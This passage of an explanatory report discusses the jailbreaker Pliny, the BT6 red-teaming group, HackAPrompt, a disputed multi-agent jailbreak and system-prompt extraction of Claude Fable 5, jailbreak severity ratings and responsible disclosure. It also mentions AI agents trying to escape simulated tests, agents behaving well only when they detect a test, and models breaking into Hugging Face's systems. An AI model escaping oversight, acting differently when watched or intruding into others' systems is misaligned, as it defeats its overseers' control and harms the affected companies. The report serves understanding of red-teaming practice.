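### The HackAPrompt track

Pliny got better terms from HackAPrompt, an AI red-teaming competition led by Sander Schulhoff. Its second edition, HackAPrompt 2.0, included a Pliny track. Pliny told Latent Space that their only condition was publishing the dataset, "which we did", and that it was a lot of data.

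A competition organizer has less to lose from publication than an AI company does. The attacks in the dataset don't embarrass the organizer, and a large public dataset can be good advertising. Anthropic, by contrast, was testing a defense it wanted to use in its own products. HackAPrompt's acceptance of Pliny's condition is therefore weak evidence that an AI lab would accept it.

John V had nothing but praise for Schulhoff on the podcast. He also said the group's incentives don't always match those of Silicon Valley investors, who expect a return.

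### Clients without names

According to its website, BT6 has worked with "multiple frontier AI labs" and with billion-dollar companies "whose products serve over a billion users". The website names none of them. The user figure could apply to each company, though only a handful are that large, or to all of them combined. The claim may also include work that operators did before they joined BT6, as the website's other totals seem to.

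Secrecy about clients is normal in security testing. A bank doesn't usually name the people it hires to test its defenses. AI labs are sometimes more open, and OpenAI has named AISI and Gray Swan as testers of its models. But a lab might hesitate to credit a group whose leader also posts jailbreaks of its products. One of the two guests complained on the podcast that everybody wants BT6 to be "their little dirty secret".

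BT6 offers potential clients encrypted channels and "total discretion" next to its email address. The offer gives little indication that the group prefers to publish its data.

Hypergame, Philip Dursey's company, offers BT6's services only under a non-disclosure agreement. Hypergame's product, Mirror Matrix, puts an AI agent in a simulated organization with made-up colleagues, documents and computer systems. If the agent tries to escape, the software can make the escape appear to succeed and record what the agent does next. The company worries that agents behave well when they detect a test, so for some clients it adds BT6's operators as human opponents who improvise.

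The software records everything the agent and the operators do in a signed log, which would be the sort of data BT6 wants published. Hypergame describes the logs as "designed for publication". It plans to release the log format and the language for describing its deceptions under an open license, but the software that runs the tests will stay proprietary. The open format will let outsiders read any log they are given, but the agreement with the client may prevent logs from being shared.

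Hypergame's intended customers include AI labs, US defense and intelligence agencies, and companies that run critical infrastructure. It also offers to install its system on classified networks. An intelligence agency is unlikely to let anyone publish how its AI agents misbehaved.

None of this breaks BT6's rule as John V states it, because he accepts secrecy when a client insists. But with that exception, the rule restricts BT6 very little, since the group could ask every client for open data, be refused every time, and still have followed it. John V said BT6's push for open datasets was visible in some past partnerships, but HackAPrompt was the only example he or Pliny gave. BT6 hasn't said how many paying clients have agreed to open data.

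### Grants instead of investors

Pliny is stricter about investors than BT6 is about data. On the podcast, Pliny said they had turned down many tempting offers over the past couple of years. They believe that work on very powerful AI leaves no room for bad incentives, and that being even a tenth of a degree off course could be fatal. They see themselves as a steward and say getting rich was never the goal.

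A start-up that takes investors' money usually has to grow fast enough to attract more. For a jailbreaking company, the quickest way to grow might be to sell a filter to large businesses and keep the best attacks secret so that competitors can't copy the filter. Alessio, one of the podcast's hosts and an investor in security companies, largely agreed, saying that what a start-up must do to reach its next round of funding often conflicts with what matters in security.

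Pliny accepts donations and grants. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) list Pliny among the recipients of an open-source AI grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They don't give the amount, but they stress that the grant is "not an investment", so the firm gets no share in Pliny's work and can't demand a return.

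A grant can still influence somebody who hopes for another one. The risk seems small here, since the program supports open-source work that Pliny would presumably do anyway. The grant went to Pliny personally, and the announcement doesn't mention BT6.

Pliny's refusal to take investment doesn't bind companies run by other BT6 operators. Dursey's company, Hypergame, lists four investment firms on its website. BT6 can therefore stay free of investors even if some of its work comes through Hypergame, which has them.

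### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. In an X post whose ID dates it to June 10, Pliny announced that they had jailbroken Fable 5 using several AI agents together. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

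Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information anyone could find.

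When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic can pass the request to an older, less capable model, which answers instead. Some of Pliny's screenshots might show such answers, which could explain the first objection. This is a guess, and neither side has published enough to confirm or rule it out.

The system prompt matters less, since Anthropic says it publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that Pliny's version is genuine.

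Part of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". If Fable 5 gave an answer that its guardrails should have blocked, Pliny can fairly call that a jailbreak even if the answer was widely available. Anthropic's spokesperson used a narrower definition, but the company didn't keep to it. Three weeks later, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreaks reported so far as "minor", meaning that they had unlocked only things the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic had not seen a universal jailbreak of the model by then.

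#### Why the model disappeared

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic says this happened because the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic doesn't mention Pliny in its account, though his post had appeared two days earlier.

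Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, accepted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. But his post is only two sentences long and doesn't address Anthropic's objections.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new model releases. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that finding is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

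The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### How Anthropic wants to rate jailbreaks

After the withdrawal, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. With such a scale, a government might not treat every jailbreak as an emergency. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan also included a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

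The draft from Anthropic covers jailbreaks that help with hacking and rates them from 0 to 4. The rating combines four scores:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily somebody can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets a rating of 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic would presumably give Pliny's Fable 5 results a 0 if the answers about hacking contained only public information.

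The fourth score, which bears directly on open data, is highest for a jailbreak that is already public and can be zero for one that a trusted person keeps confidential. Pliny could therefore make a serious jailbreak count as more serious just by posting it on X. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because more people can use a public jailbreak. The score leaves out the benefits of publication, such as letting other developers test their own models. Anthropic has also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 privately.

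Other testers have adopted a similar compromise. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like conventional security flaws, so the organization tells the developer about them before it tells the public, but it also wants to preserve its freedom to publish. Pliny had already said they could accept a similar delay.

### The jailbreak Pliny held back

On July 24, 2026, Pliny announced that they were withholding a universal jailbreak for responsible disclosure. They cited a fear of "more model bans".

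This was a striking decision for someone who became famous by posting jailbreaks for everyone to copy. The usual reason for responsible disclosure is to keep a weakness away from attackers until the developer has fixed it. Pliny may have had that in mind too, but the reason they gave was the risk that a jailbreak would lead to a government ban. A ban would take the model away from everyone, and Pliny wants people to have free access to capable models.

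There were other reasons to worry besides Fable 5. *Policy Pulse* reported that, at the government's request, OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted partners. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Policy Pulse*, the bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Pliny's announcement came the day after the bill was introduced, though that may be a coincidence.

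Keeping a jailbreak off X may not prevent a ban. The order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon's researchers, not a publicly posted jailbreak. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so even a private report to the company could reach the officials Pliny worries about. Private disclosure would still give the developer a chance to have a fix ready when officials call.

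It isn't clear whether the developer has fixed the weakness or whether Pliny has since published the jailbreak. There is also no sign that BT6 took part in this decision or in the attack on Fable 5. If other operators did help, Pliny's fear of bans could also affect how much of its own research the group publishes.
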